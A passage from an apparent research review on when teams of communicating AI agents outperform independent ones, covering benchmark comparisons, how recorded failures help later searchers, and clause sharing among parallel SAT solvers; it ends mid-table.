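The gain came from four of the 25 games, the only ones that teams of five ever solved. On one of these, called LP85, all 64 solo attempts had failed, but teams succeeded 65% of the time. On another, the success rate rose from 40% for five independent agents to 100% for teams. On the remaining two, it rose from 8% to 20% on one and 15% on the other. Teams also made some progress on games they didn't solve. Across all 25 games, they got further than independent agents on 18 and less far on seven.

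Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily. Park and colleagues chose an older model because a team can't improve on agents that already succeed alone. The results are therefore about searches that are hard for the workers doing them, whatever model those workers use.

The teams of five wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams used to match the teams' success rate. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves on two games, but this did not substitute for a team. On LP85, the agent's success rate was at most 10% on every level.

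### An idea that passed through three agents

In the second task, agents wrote a program to pack thousands of small tiles, shaped like Tetris pieces, into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the tiles fill, averaged over 70 hidden test cases. In three hours, the best of 60 solo agents reached 0.883 and the best of 20 teams of three (also 60 agents in total) reached 0.945. The previous record was 0.894.

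The winning team's logs show how the agents used one another's work. Agents 1 and 2 began with methods that placed every tile as low as possible. These stalled at about 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later tiles couldn't fill. Agent 1 then suggested placing each tile where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its program for this was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour.

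A lone worker might well have dropped the idea at that point. But agent 2 read the description in the log and wrote its own version without looking at agent 1's code. After some work on speed, this version raised the score to almost 0.87. Agent 2 then found a way to try every rotation and reflection of a tile within the two seconds allowed per test case, which took the score past 0.90. Agent 3 also counted the walls of the box as contacts, so that tiles would fit snugly into corners. Further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

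The strongest solo agent had also tried placing tiles by contact, but its version never became as good. Other teams considered testing every rotation and reflection, but ran into the time limit. The idea was available to many agents, and most of the gain came from agent 2's implementation.

Solo agents improved when they had up to 72 hours, but they still didn't catch up with the teams. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 12 solo runs scored 0.893 and the better of two teams of four scored 0.922. These are only the best runs, so they show what a team can reach but are weak evidence of how a typical team performs.

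The third task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a 1,957-byte program, smaller than the best known human solution of 2,461 bytes. The best of four agents working independently had a 3,160-byte program. The comparison included only one team.

Here a branch that had fallen behind proved useful. Agent 1 had found a way to store fewer numbers, but its program took 1,993 bytes when the team's best took 1,970. Agent 1 then combined its method with a component agent 2 had designed, which cut the program to 1,959 bytes, and agent 2 saved two more. A worker who looked only at the list of best scores would have had no reason to examine agent 1's branch.

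### Why sharing partial progress can help

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. Suppose a task has three steps. Worker 1 would need 1, 5 and 2 hours for them, and worker 2 would need 4, 1 and 3 hours. Each would take eight hours alone. If they share each step as soon as either completes it, they finish in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

In general, let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time worker *i* needs for step *j*. The fastest independent worker takes

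minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ,

and a team takes

Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ,

which is never longer. An independent worker has to be quick at every step, while a team needs only one quick worker at each step, and it can be a different one each time.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose each step takes a worker one hour on average, with the same chance of success in every minute. Five communicating workers then take two hours on average to finish ten steps, while the fastest of five independent workers takes about 6.6 hours. If the task has only one step, both take 12 minutes on average.

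Copying reduces the advantage. If the five workers follow one another so closely that they amount to two separate searches, their average time for ten steps rises from two hours to five. The model also makes three generous assumptions: that workers can take over one another's progress without extra effort, that reading and writing take no time, and that the evaluator recognises every improvement.

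### Small budgets

Reading and writing took time in the experiments, and the teams were behind at first. They trailed the independent agents on the games until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and on the digit task for about the first hour. A team member that got ahead in a game also had to wait for the others, though it could read their notes in the meantime.

If the total number of moves is small enough, a team never overcomes this disadvantage. Park and colleagues divided one agent's moves among five communicating agents on the two games they had used for the long solo runs. The team never got past the first level on LP85 or the third level on the other game. A single agent with all the moves did better on both. A fifth of the moves probably wasn't enough for any agent to discover something worth sharing.

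This is discouraging for workers with ten minutes each, because splitting a fixed amount of work into smaller portions can leave every worker below the point where communication starts to help. Most of the successful results instead come from adding workers who each have a reasonable budget.

### When the evaluator can't recognise progress

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 practical computing tasks, such as configuring a mailing list. Park and colleagues found no benefit from communication on it:

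| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.5% |
| Two independent agents, counting either success | 62.4% |
| Two communicating agents | 60.7% |

The official evaluator runs only after the agents have finished, so until then they have partial checks at best. In the mailing-list task, for example, the available test checks whether people can subscribe, but the final grading also checks whether they can unsubscribe and whether announcements arrive. An agent therefore can't be sure that a colleague's solution is better than its own. In the model's terms, the task has only one verifiable step.

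The independent agents also had the advantage of submitting two results, either of which could pass, while the team submitted one. The difference between 62.4% and 60.7% is only about one and a half tasks, too small to show that communication did harm.

Similar results are common when agents discuss questions without outside feedback. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where the system beat a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared when the same model could answer several times. For example, Choi, Zhu and Li tested debate, in which five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A single agent was right 67.0% of the time, and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five agents who never communicated was right 74.7% of the time and used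 less computation than debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves a result that helps explain this. If all the agents start with the same information and get none from outside, their discussion can't add information about the answer. It can still help them think, but so can more independent attempts. An exploratory search with a good evaluator is different because every test adds information that the other workers don't have.

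*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better than teams on questions that require linking several facts when both use the same number of thinking tokens. Teams can become competitive when a single agent has trouble using everything in its context.

### Parts that depend on one another

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the same kind of team scored 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

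The financial questions split easily because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news, without either waiting for the other. The planning tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Most of the messages between them were unnecessary.

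Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at most, because their formula for predicting performance accounts for only about 37% of the variation and the models they tested are at least a year old.

Anthropic tested teams on finding security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, a task with few dependencies. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each with an assigned section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

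The team used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents, but around half of its finds were outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per find. The freedom to search elsewhere may therefore explain more of the difference than communication does. The team also missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens in total. An organiser who wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible would benefit from using both methods.

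Agents had much more trouble when they built a game together, because one agent's code often affected another's. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of their changes into the main copy of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared code extensively and merged most of its changes, but its games were also bad.

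Dividing information among agents can also lead to worse decisions. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, and each knew some decisive facts that the others didn't. The group picked the better option in only 17% to 36% of cases with most models, and in about 85% with Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Agents in the groups often failed to mention what only they knew, or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

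### Several small teams

Wang and colleagues also gave their 12 long tasks to teams of ten agents that shared a forum and had no leader. On eight tasks, the average team beat the best of ten independent agents. The other four show some limits of communication. On two, results varied so much between teams that relying on a single team was risky. On another, ten independent agents already came close to the best known score. On the last, almost every attempt failed completely, so the agents had little to share.

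When 100 agents were split into ten separate teams of ten, the best team's result beat that of a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. It also beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a formal proof-writing task, the best small team scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best independent agent scored 19.0.

This fits normally distributed scores, where the best of 100 is only about one standard deviation higher than the best of ten. If teams and agents vary equally, ten separate teams therefore beat 100 independent agents when the average team is more than one standard deviation better than the average agent. On a machine learning task, the average team was 2.3 standard deviations better. A single team of 100 gains nothing from this variation because it produces only one result. However, each task had only one or two runs with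 100 agents, and the forum's index no longer listed every post at that size.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues found that teams with a manager did worse than independent agents. The manager assigned all the work and collected the reports, while the workers couldn't communicate with each other. The teams did worse partly because workers had to wait for the manager. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives two general reasons to expect such problems: agents lose information when they condense their reasoning into short messages, and a central agent can read only a limited number of those messages. The financial teams did well with a leader, probably because the leader could tell from the start how the task divided into parts.

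### Faster but no cheaper

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents with one on a scheduling problem, with five runs of each. The agents wrote programs, and a database kept every attempt and its score. Four agents reached good solutions sooner, but for the same money they did no better than one.

The single agent in this experiment was a series of short-lived workers. When it stalled or its context became expensive, it recorded what it had learned, and a fresh agent continued from the database. So the experiment compares one worker at a time with four at a time, all using the same kind of record. This may be why the single agent kept up, while Park and colleagues' single agent did not, even with five times the moves.

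The fresh starts seem to have helped in themselves. After more than five submissions without progress, a new session was more likely than a continued one to improve the best score, and its improvements were larger. This is only suggestive, since the agents partly chose when to stop. In a better-controlled test, Farahbakhsh and colleagues continued the same search with and without advice from a second agent that had read the earlier sessions. With the advice, a fresh agent beat the previous best within two submissions in 73% of 15 cases, compared with 33% without it.

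The form of the record also affects how much work coordination takes. When the researchers replaced the database with ordinary files, fresh agents made 1.4 times as many calls to the model before submitting anything. They had to open and sort all the files to find the highest-scoring attempts, a task that takes one query in a database.

*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce how much agents read by having them exchange only what they need. A small model condenses each stretch of an agent's work into a short note. If a note looks relevant to another agent, that agent can ask for details, and the model answers from the full record. With two agents, the system answered 71.2% of a set of hard web research questions, compared with 56.2% for a single agent and 59.0% for two agents under a planner. The main comparison doesn't include two isolated agents that each work on the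 whole question, so it can't show how much of the gain came from communication. In larger teams of identical agents, the average agent's performance stopped improving at about five agents.

Short notes can also give the wrong emphasis. In one run, the task was to identify a historic building that met eight conditions. The notes recorded that a Texas prison farm failed some of them, but also called it the only confirmed match for an unusual clue. The agent that read these notes incorrectly gave the prison farm as its answer.

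The table below lists the main comparisons. Most rows differ in several ways, so the clearest contrasts are between the first two rows, which differ only in budget, and the last two, which differ mainly in how much each step depends on the others.

| Search | Budget per worker | Evaluator | Dependence between parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grid games, five agents | One agent's full budget | Game confirms each completed level | High | Team beat five independent agents |
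| Same games, five agents | A fifth of one agent's budget | Game confirms each completed level | High | Team did worse than one agent |
| Tile packing, three agents | Three hours | Score for every program | High | Best team 0.945, best solo agent 0.883 |
| Digit recognition, four agents | 96 hours | Exact size and accuracy | High | Team 1,957 bytes, best solo agent 3,160 |
| Terminal-Bench, two agents | Set by each task | Partial checks until the end | Varies by task | Team 60.7%, two independent agents 62.4% |
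| Vulnerability search, 45 agents | Larger total for the team | Other agents and an arbiter | Low | Similar cost per find in the core code |
| Scheduling program, four agents | Same total spending as one agent | Score for every program | High | Faster than one agent, no cheaper |
| Financial analysis with a lead agent | One agent's budget, divided | Lead agent checks the work | Low | Team 63.1%, one agent 34.9% |
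| Minecraft planning with a lead agent | One agent's budget, divided | Lead agent checks the work | High | Team 28.2%, one agent 56.8% |

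## Recording failed attempts so that others can use them

Most attempts in a search fail, and many of the failures go unrecorded. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Published papers usually leave out failed attempts, so the next team may pay to repeat them.

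Even a single worker can repeat its own failures. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, an agent without a record of earlier attempts tried an idea 19 minutes into a run and abandoned it when it visibly failed. Almost six hours into the run, the agent tried the same idea again.

### What an entry should contain

A useful entry gives what the worker tried, what it assumed, how far it got, the evidence of failure, and what would justify another try. Suppose that in the crash hunt, before anyone suspects midnight, a worker tests whether the clock matters. A bad entry would be "Tried another time zone. The clock isn't the problem." A good entry for the same attempt could look like this:

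| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Ran version 412 on one test machine with the clock set to Tokyo time |
| Assumption | A clock bug would cause a crash within a few hours at any time of day |
| Progress | Six hours, from 10:00 to 16:00 by the machine's clock |
| Evidence | No crash, but the program crashes only about once a week |
| Reason to try again | Crashes turn out to cluster at some time of day |

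If crashes happen at random, once a week on average, a six-hour run has about a 96% chance of finishing without one. The test therefore gives almost no evidence about the clock, but nobody could tell that from the bad entry. Someone who later notices that the crashes happen near midnight can see from the good entry that the run never reached midnight.

Some systems already store failures in a fixed format. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that fills in tables of facts from the web. For each failure, the team's failure memory records the type, a signature that identifies the attempt within the task, advice on what to do instead, the number of times the failure has recurred, and the latest occurrence. Agents see only the entries relevant to their role, and each recurrence strengthens the warning not to retry.

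This format suits obstacles such as blocked websites. In one run, the agents had to list three journals' articles about migration, and some publishers' websites repeatedly blocked them. The agents switched to open databases of academic papers, filled 96.3% of the table and left the rest blank. A count of repeated failures is weaker evidence against an idea than against a website, because five workers can all fail at a good idea for the same avoidable reason.

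Zhang and colleagues tested the system with and without its library of search methods, which it refines using both successful and failed runs. With the library, agents made 39.1% fewer searches, and the accuracy score rose from 78.3 to 80.3 out of 100. The researchers did not test the system without its failure memory, so it is unknown how much of this improvement came from recorded failures.

### When recording pays

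Suppose an entry takes *w* minutes to write, and each of *m* later workers spends *r* minutes reading it. Without the entry, each would repeat the failure with probability *q*, at a cost of *c* minutes. The entry saves each worker *qc* − *r* minutes on average, so recording pays when

*m*(*qc* − *r*) > *w*.

For example, suppose an entry takes five minutes to write and half a minute to read, and each of ten later workers would otherwise have a 5% chance of repeating an hour-long failure. The entry saves each worker an average of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 minutes, or 25 minutes for all ten. Subtracting the time spent writing leaves a net saving of 20 minutes.

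The result is different for workers with only ten minutes each, because they lose at most ten minutes by repeating a failure. With the same 5% chance of repeating it, the entry saves each reader an average of half a minute but takes half a minute to read, so the workers never recover the time spent writing it, however many of them read it. The entry can still save time overall if workers look up only what they are about to try. If looking something up takes almost no time, the condition becomes *mq*(*c* − *r*) > *w*. Twenty ten-minute workers would then save 9.5 minutes in total, while writing the entry takes five.

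So far, this assumes that the branch really is a dead end. Let *p* be the probability that it is good after all, and *V* the time the team loses if nobody returns to it. Without the entry, at least one of the *m* workers would have tried the branch again with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. If every reader obeys the entry, and another try would have succeeded, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ)*V*.

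In the example with ten workers, the chance that somebody would have tried again is 40%. If there is a 10% chance that the branch is good, the expected gain of 20 minutes disappears once *V* exceeds about 500 minutes, or just over eight hours. A project that lasts weeks could easily lose more time than that by missing the right approach. A clear account of the evidence reduces this risk because readers can judge whether to follow the entry. If it lowers the chance of wrongly avoiding a good branch from 10% to 2%, the threshold rises to about 42 hours.

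### False dead ends

Some false dead ends are sound ideas that a worker carried out badly or an evaluator mishandled. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that improves programs by trial and error and can rewrite its own search methods as it works. It had up to 100 attempts per task, and in each one a short-lived worker edited an earlier program but could not run it.

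One task was to speed up a calculation that neural networks perform on graphics chips. Seven of the first eight programs failed. The agent traced the failures to the evaluator, which recognised a certain kind of code only if the line that loaded it had no indentation. With that line moved, one of the failed programs ran 12.44 times as fast as the standard version. Recording only a score of zero would have made a very good design look worthless, but the error message would have shown that nobody had yet measured its speed.

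On another task, a bug in the agent's selection rule made it keep the five weakest programs and discard the strongest. After correcting the rule, the agent revived a discarded program, and the final winner descended from it. It could do this only because it had kept the code of every attempt. A failure entry should therefore link to the work itself.

Repairing failed programs is not always worthwhile. On a third task, the agent first used 15% of its selections for repairs, then cut this to 8%. It stopped making repairs after the only repaired program scored 1,113, when the best programs were scoring over 9,000.

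Other dead ends are false because the approach failed under conditions that no longer hold. In the tile-packing experiment, some teams gave up on testing every rotation because it took too long, but it worked once another team had a faster program. An entry should therefore give the versions of the problem and the code. Liu and colleagues suggest also recording which kind of model failed, so that stronger models can discount failures that may not apply to them.

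### How far back to look

A worker can avoid repeating earlier failures only if it sees the relevant ones. On one programming-contest problem, the Organon agent first gave each worker a list of edits that others had tried on the same program. Five of ten attempts then repeated one idea within a single line of descent, so the agent extended the list to cover all the program's ancestors. Next, four workers pursued the same idea in "cousin" programs, which had different parents, so the agent began checking for repetition across the whole run.

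The best score on this problem rose from 3.67 million to 8.88 million, but the agent also changed many other things during the run, including how it chose programs and how large an edit it allowed. Ahmed and colleagues ran each task once and did not test the changes separately, so it is unknown how much the longer lists contributed. A list covering the whole run also takes longer to read, which raises *r* for every worker.

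Longer lists can't help workers that start at the same time. On another contest problem, four of eight simultaneous attempts made the same change, and all four lowered the score. The agent then ran at most three workers at once and wrote each worker's instructions only when that worker started, to include the latest results.

The agent also found that some of its records contained almost nothing useful. One summary copied the first line of each worker's report, which was always the same remark about checking the program. In another case, workers labelled their ideas by topic so that the agent could favour untried topics, but the software could not read the labels. The agent noticed only when its log showed no topics. In both cases, the workers had written proper reports, but the information was lost before anyone could use it.

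### Whether visible failures narrow the search

A list of failures could also lead workers to think the same way as their predecessors. Liu and colleagues found evidence on both sides when they tested the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a package of files meant to replace the conventional paper. The package contains the claims, the code, the raw results and a graph of the whole exploration. For each dead end, the graph records the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.

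In the first test, agents had to find answers to 35 questions about failed attempts and rejected alternatives. Agents with the package scored 81.4%, and agents with a conventional write-up and code scored 15.7%. The difference is unsurprising because the write-up contained little about failures. Agents with the package also read more than twice as much text per question.

In a harder test, Liu and colleagues checked whether the records helped agents improve on earlier work. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had eight hours and up to $50 to beat a reference solution on five tasks. One agent had a paper-style write-up, and the other had the package, including records of what earlier agents had tried. The researchers removed every attempt that had beaten the reference, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

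The agent with the records made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On a task about solving programming problems in Rust, it chose a promising approach after nine minutes. The other agent spent about six hours rewording prompts before it noticed the same idea. The agent with the records also finished ahead on this task and two others.

On the remaining two tasks, the agent with the records lost its early lead. The first task was to write faster code for a graphics chip. The agent with the records stayed with a design recommended in them, while the other agent kept redesigning its program and after 48 minutes thought of compressing the input, an idea that was not in the records. The second task was to design a language model under unusual restrictions. The agent with the records tried every alternative listed in them, while the other agent spent the eight hours improving one design.

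The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite results on these two tasks (lower scores are better):

| Task | Sonnet 4.5 with the records | Sonnet 4.5 with the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics-chip code | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Restricted language model | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the records help most when they contain ideas the agent would not have found by itself. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single run for each agent and task. The records included partial successes and recommended techniques as well as failures. In the graphics-chip task, the agent kept following a recommendation, so recommendations may have narrowed its search more than the recorded failures did.

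An AI reviewer can also use these records to reject proposals automatically. When Liu and colleagues planted 23 claims that recommended an approach listed as a dead end, an AI reviewer caught all of them. But if an approach were wrongly listed as a dead end, such a reviewer would reject a correct claim just as readily.

### Unreported failures in science and industry

Judging a recorded failure only by how many repeats it prevents can undervalue it, because many failures together may reveal a pattern. For *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues looked for such patterns in nearly 4,000 chemical reactions, which they collected from a decade of work in one laboratory. Many of the reactions were failures that nobody had entered into a computer before.

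Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that the researchers described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a program to predict which conditions would produce crystals. With new combinations of ingredients, the program's predictions succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the researchers' own. The researchers then turned the program's model into a flowchart, which led to three new hypotheses about what different groups of ingredients need.

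The failed reactions were essential because a program can't learn what separates success from failure without examples of both. The comparison with chemists doesn't show how much each additional failure improved the predictions. Describing every reaction by the same properties also helped, but this would be much harder for the varied attempts in a crash hunt.

Scientists have tried to publish more failures before, for example in journals of negative results. Liu and colleagues attribute the limited success of these efforts to the extra, unrewarded work they required of researchers. Their software extracts decisions and dead ends from a researcher's conversations with an AI agent at the end of each session. This brings the effort of writing a record, *w*, close to zero, but only for people who work with such an agent throughout.

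Competing firms have a further reason not to report failures, which Akcigit and Liu (2013) model in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*. Two firms start on a risky line of research that may lead to a valuable product or a dead end. A second line offers a smaller but certain reward, and on either line only the first firm to succeed gets paid. Each firm can see the other's successes, but not its failures or which line it is working on. A firm that discovers the dead end therefore switches to the safe line without telling its rival, which keeps working on the risky one.

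Secrecy can also make a firm give up too early. Suppose a firm thinks the risky line has a 60% chance of being good, and its rival would have had a result by now with 80% probability. The rival has announced nothing. If the line is good, the chance of this silence is 20%. If the line is a dead end, silence is certain, because the rival hides failures. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the line is good falls to

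0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1) = 23%.

The firm may now switch to the safe line even though the risky one is good. If both firms reliably reported dead ends, the firm could infer from silence only that its rival had no result yet, and the estimate would stay at 60%.

In Akcigit and Liu's model of two firms, each firm prefers to hide its dead ends whenever the safe line of research has any value. Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments from both firms in advance and use them to reward whichever firm discloses a dead end. Agents that work for one organiser have less reason to hide failures, but an organiser who rewards only the agent with the best score could create the same problem.

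Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how drug companies respond when they learn that a rival's drug has failed. The news could encourage a company to continue, because it would face less competition, or to stop, because its own drug might fail for the same reason. Krieger found that the second effect was stronger, especially when the two drugs were for the same market and used similar technology. Stopping saves money if the drugs share a flaw. But if the rival's drug failed because of a wrong dose or a badly designed trial, a company that stops may be abandoning a drug that works.

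## Sharing proved dead ends: conflict clauses in SAT and constraint solvers

Some programs that solve logic problems record a dead end only after proving that it is one. Thousands of copies of such a program can therefore share their dead ends without assessing how reliable each one is. Failures in other kinds of search can be less certain, because a badly designed drug trial or a test run of only six hours can make a good idea look like a dead end.

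The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some setting of a formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true. A SAT solver usually receives the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals, which are variables or their negations, with "or", so (x or not y) is true when x is true or y is false. The solver looks for a setting that makes every clause true. If none exists, the formula is unsatisfiable. Engineers often hope for that answer, for example when a solution would describe a way for a circuit to fail.

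### How a solver learns from a conflict

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, a form of backtracking search that works out why each branch failed. Suppose a formula includes these two clauses among many others:

(not x or not y or z)

(not x or not y or not z)

The solver goes through five steps:

1. Decide. It guesses that x is true and later that y is true.
2. Propagate. It works out what follows. In the first clause, "not x" and "not y" are now false, so z must be true.
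3. Meet a conflict. The second clause requires z to be false.
4. Derive a clause. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guesses about x and y, and adds (not x or not y) to its list.
5. Jump back. It returns to the point just after it set x to true. The new clause now forces y to be false.

Suppose the solver had guessed ten other variables between x and y, none of which contributed to the conflict. A solver that only backtracks could reach the same contradiction 1,024 times, once for each setting of those ten variables. A solver that uses the learned clause jumps back past all ten guesses at once and doesn't reach that contradiction again.

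In the four-letter puzzle, three failures that began with AAA did not show whether the third move or the opening was wrong. A SAT solver identifies guesses that led to a contradiction by tracing it back, although the clause it derives may include more guesses than necessary. Solvers also restart often, which protects them against heavy-tailed running times, but they keep the learned clauses.

### Why the clause holds for every solver

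A second solver working on the same formula might start by guessing that y is true. If it has received (not x or not y), it immediately sets x to false and never searches the quarter of all possible assignments where both are true. In this small example, the solver would have found the contradiction almost at once anyway. But a clause can also result from thousands of earlier conflicts, and a solver that receives it can skip all that work.

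The clause is valid for the second solver because it follows from the original formula. If z is true, the second original clause requires x or y to be false, and if z is false, the first one does. The learned clause includes the first solver's guesses that x and y were true as conditions, rather than assuming them. Unlike an entry in a research team's log of failures, a correctly derived clause can't make another solver avoid a good branch, whatever that solver's guesses or settings.

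Solvers can safely share learned clauses only if they start from the same formula. Suppose an organiser assigns one solver the part of the space where x is true by adding x to its formula as a fact. The solver will then learn "not y" instead of "not x or not y", and "not y" may not hold where x is false. The solver has to treat x as an assumption for its clauses to remain valid elsewhere.

Preprocessing, in which a solver simplifies the formula, can also interfere with sharing. A common technique eliminates some variables, and the solver must then discard any incoming clause that mentions them. *MallobSat* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2024), which describes a system that runs solvers on thousands of processor cores, reports that elimination sometimes made about 90% of incoming clauses unusable. *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere) calls this a language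 barrier. In its test on 768 cores, solvers could import an average of 62% of the clauses they received.

Breaking symmetries can make sharing unsafe, whereas eliminating variables only loses information. Suppose x and y are interchangeable, and exactly one of them is true in every solution. One solver's preprocessor can save time by ruling out the solutions where x is true, because each has a mirror image where y is true. If another solver rules out the solutions where y is true, and the two solvers exchange clauses, they may wrongly conclude that no solution exists.

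Constraint solvers, which handle variables with more than two values, learn from conflicts in a similar way. Suppose that three exams need different time slots, and the third can only be in slot 1 or 2. If the first exam is in slot 1 and the second in slot 2, no slot is left for the third. The solver can record that pair of choices as a nogood, a combination that no solution contains. The nogood holds however the solver schedules the rest of the timetable. Many constraint solvers now turn nogoods into clauses and use the same learning method as SAT solvers. One of these, OR-Tools CP-SAT, won three categories of MiniZinc's 2026 competition, including the parallel category (MiniZinc, 2026).

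### Choosing which clauses to share

Solvers can't share everything they learn. If 3,072 solvers each learned 1,000 clauses a second and sent them all to one another, each would receive about three million a second. Every clause takes up memory and slows propagation, so even a solver working alone regularly deletes clauses.

The simplest filter shares only short clauses. A clause with *n* literals rules out one assignment in 2ⁿ, so a clause with two literals rules out a quarter of the space, while one with 30 rules out about a billionth. Short clauses also take less bandwidth to send.

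Another filter, literal block distance (LBD), counts how many separate guesses a clause's literals depend on. Suppose a solver guesses that a is true, which forces b and c to be true, and then guesses that d is true, which forces e to be true. The clause (not b or not c or not e) has three literals but an LBD of 2, because b and c both depend on the guess that a is true. Clauses with a low LBD tend to be useful again to the solver that learned them.

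However, a clause's LBD depends on the guesses one solver made. To test whether LBD is useful to other solvers, Schreiber and colleagues shuffled the values among shared clauses of the same length. The system solved 290 problems with shuffled values and 289 with the real ones. Although a shared clause is true for every solver, one solver's LBD apparently doesn't predict how useful the clause will be to the others.

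Fixed limits on length or LBD let through too many clauses on some problems and too few on others. MallobSat instead sets a total volume and fills it with the shortest clauses available. It groups solvers into processes, which it arranges in a tree. About twice a second, each process sends its best clauses up the tree. At each junction, the system merges the lists, removes duplicates, and cuts off the longest clauses if the list exceeds a limit. The final list then goes to everyone. For a part of the tree with *u* processes, the limit is

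*b*(*u*) = *L* − (*L* − *s*)e^(−*s*(*u* − 1)/(*L* − *s*)),

where *s* is the allowance for one process and *L* is the maximum for the whole system, both counted in literals. For example, if *s* is 5,000 and *L* is 250,000, ten processes can share about 46,000 literals, nearly ten times as many as one. But 128 processes can share only about 232,000, instead of the 640,000 that a fixed allowance for each process would give. Beyond a certain size, adding solvers improves the quality of the shared clauses more than it increases their number.

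Solvers also often learn the same clause at different times. Each process therefore remembers which of its clauses the system has recently shared, and the system blocks repeats for 15 seconds. After that, the system can share the clause again, because some solvers may have deleted it. This filter blocked 52% of clauses in a test on 349 problems, but raised the number solved only from 322 to 325. It helped much more on certain software verification problems, where it at least doubled the speed.

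### From four cores to 3,072

A portfolio solver runs several different solvers on the same problem and stops when one of them finishes. Without communication, this is best@k with workers that use different methods. ManySAT, introduced in 2010, ran four solvers with different settings on four cores and had them share clauses of up to eight literals.

*HordeSat* (Balyo, Sanders and Sinz, 2015) extended this design to 2,048 cores. The median speed-up over a single solver was 13.8 on 1,024 cores and 13.1 on 2,048, so doubling the number of cores didn't help on a typical problem. Each process had a fixed amount of space in the shared list and often left some of it unused, and the same clause could appear in the list many times. HordeSat also used a compact filter that sometimes mistook a new clause for one it had already seen.

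Schreiber and Sanders redesigned the sharing to fix these problems. They tested MallobSat on 400 competition problems with a limit of five minutes each. The speed-ups in this table cover only problems that a leading single-core solver could also solve when it had 32 hours:

| Cores | Problems solved | Median speed-up | Speed-up per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 257 | 6.5 | 27% |
| 96 | 305 | 10.9 | 11% |
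| 384 | 321 | 19.0 | 4.9% |
| 1,536 | 331 | 32.9 | 2.1% |
| 3,072 | 337 | 41.0 | 1.3% |

The single-core solver solved 154 problems in five minutes, so most of the computing power of 3,072 cores brings little benefit on a typical problem. Harder problems benefit more. On those that took the single-core solver more than an hour, the mean speed-up was 419, a parallel efficiency of about 14%.

On 1,536 cores, MallobSat had a mean speed-up of 37, compared with 16 for an updated HordeSat. Part of the difference came from newer underlying solvers. When both systems used the same underlying solver, MallobSat's speed-up was 21.

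### What sharing adds to a portfolio

Schreiber and Sanders also separated the effect of sharing from the effect of using varied solvers. They ran 768 copies of one solver on 349 problems, with and without sharing, and with either varied or identical settings:

| Settings | Sharing | Satisfiable problems solved | Unsatisfiable problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | 158 | 166 | 324 |
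| Identical | Yes | 157 | 166 | 323 |
| Varied | No | 153 | 70 | 223 |
| Identical | No | 77 | 43 | 120 |

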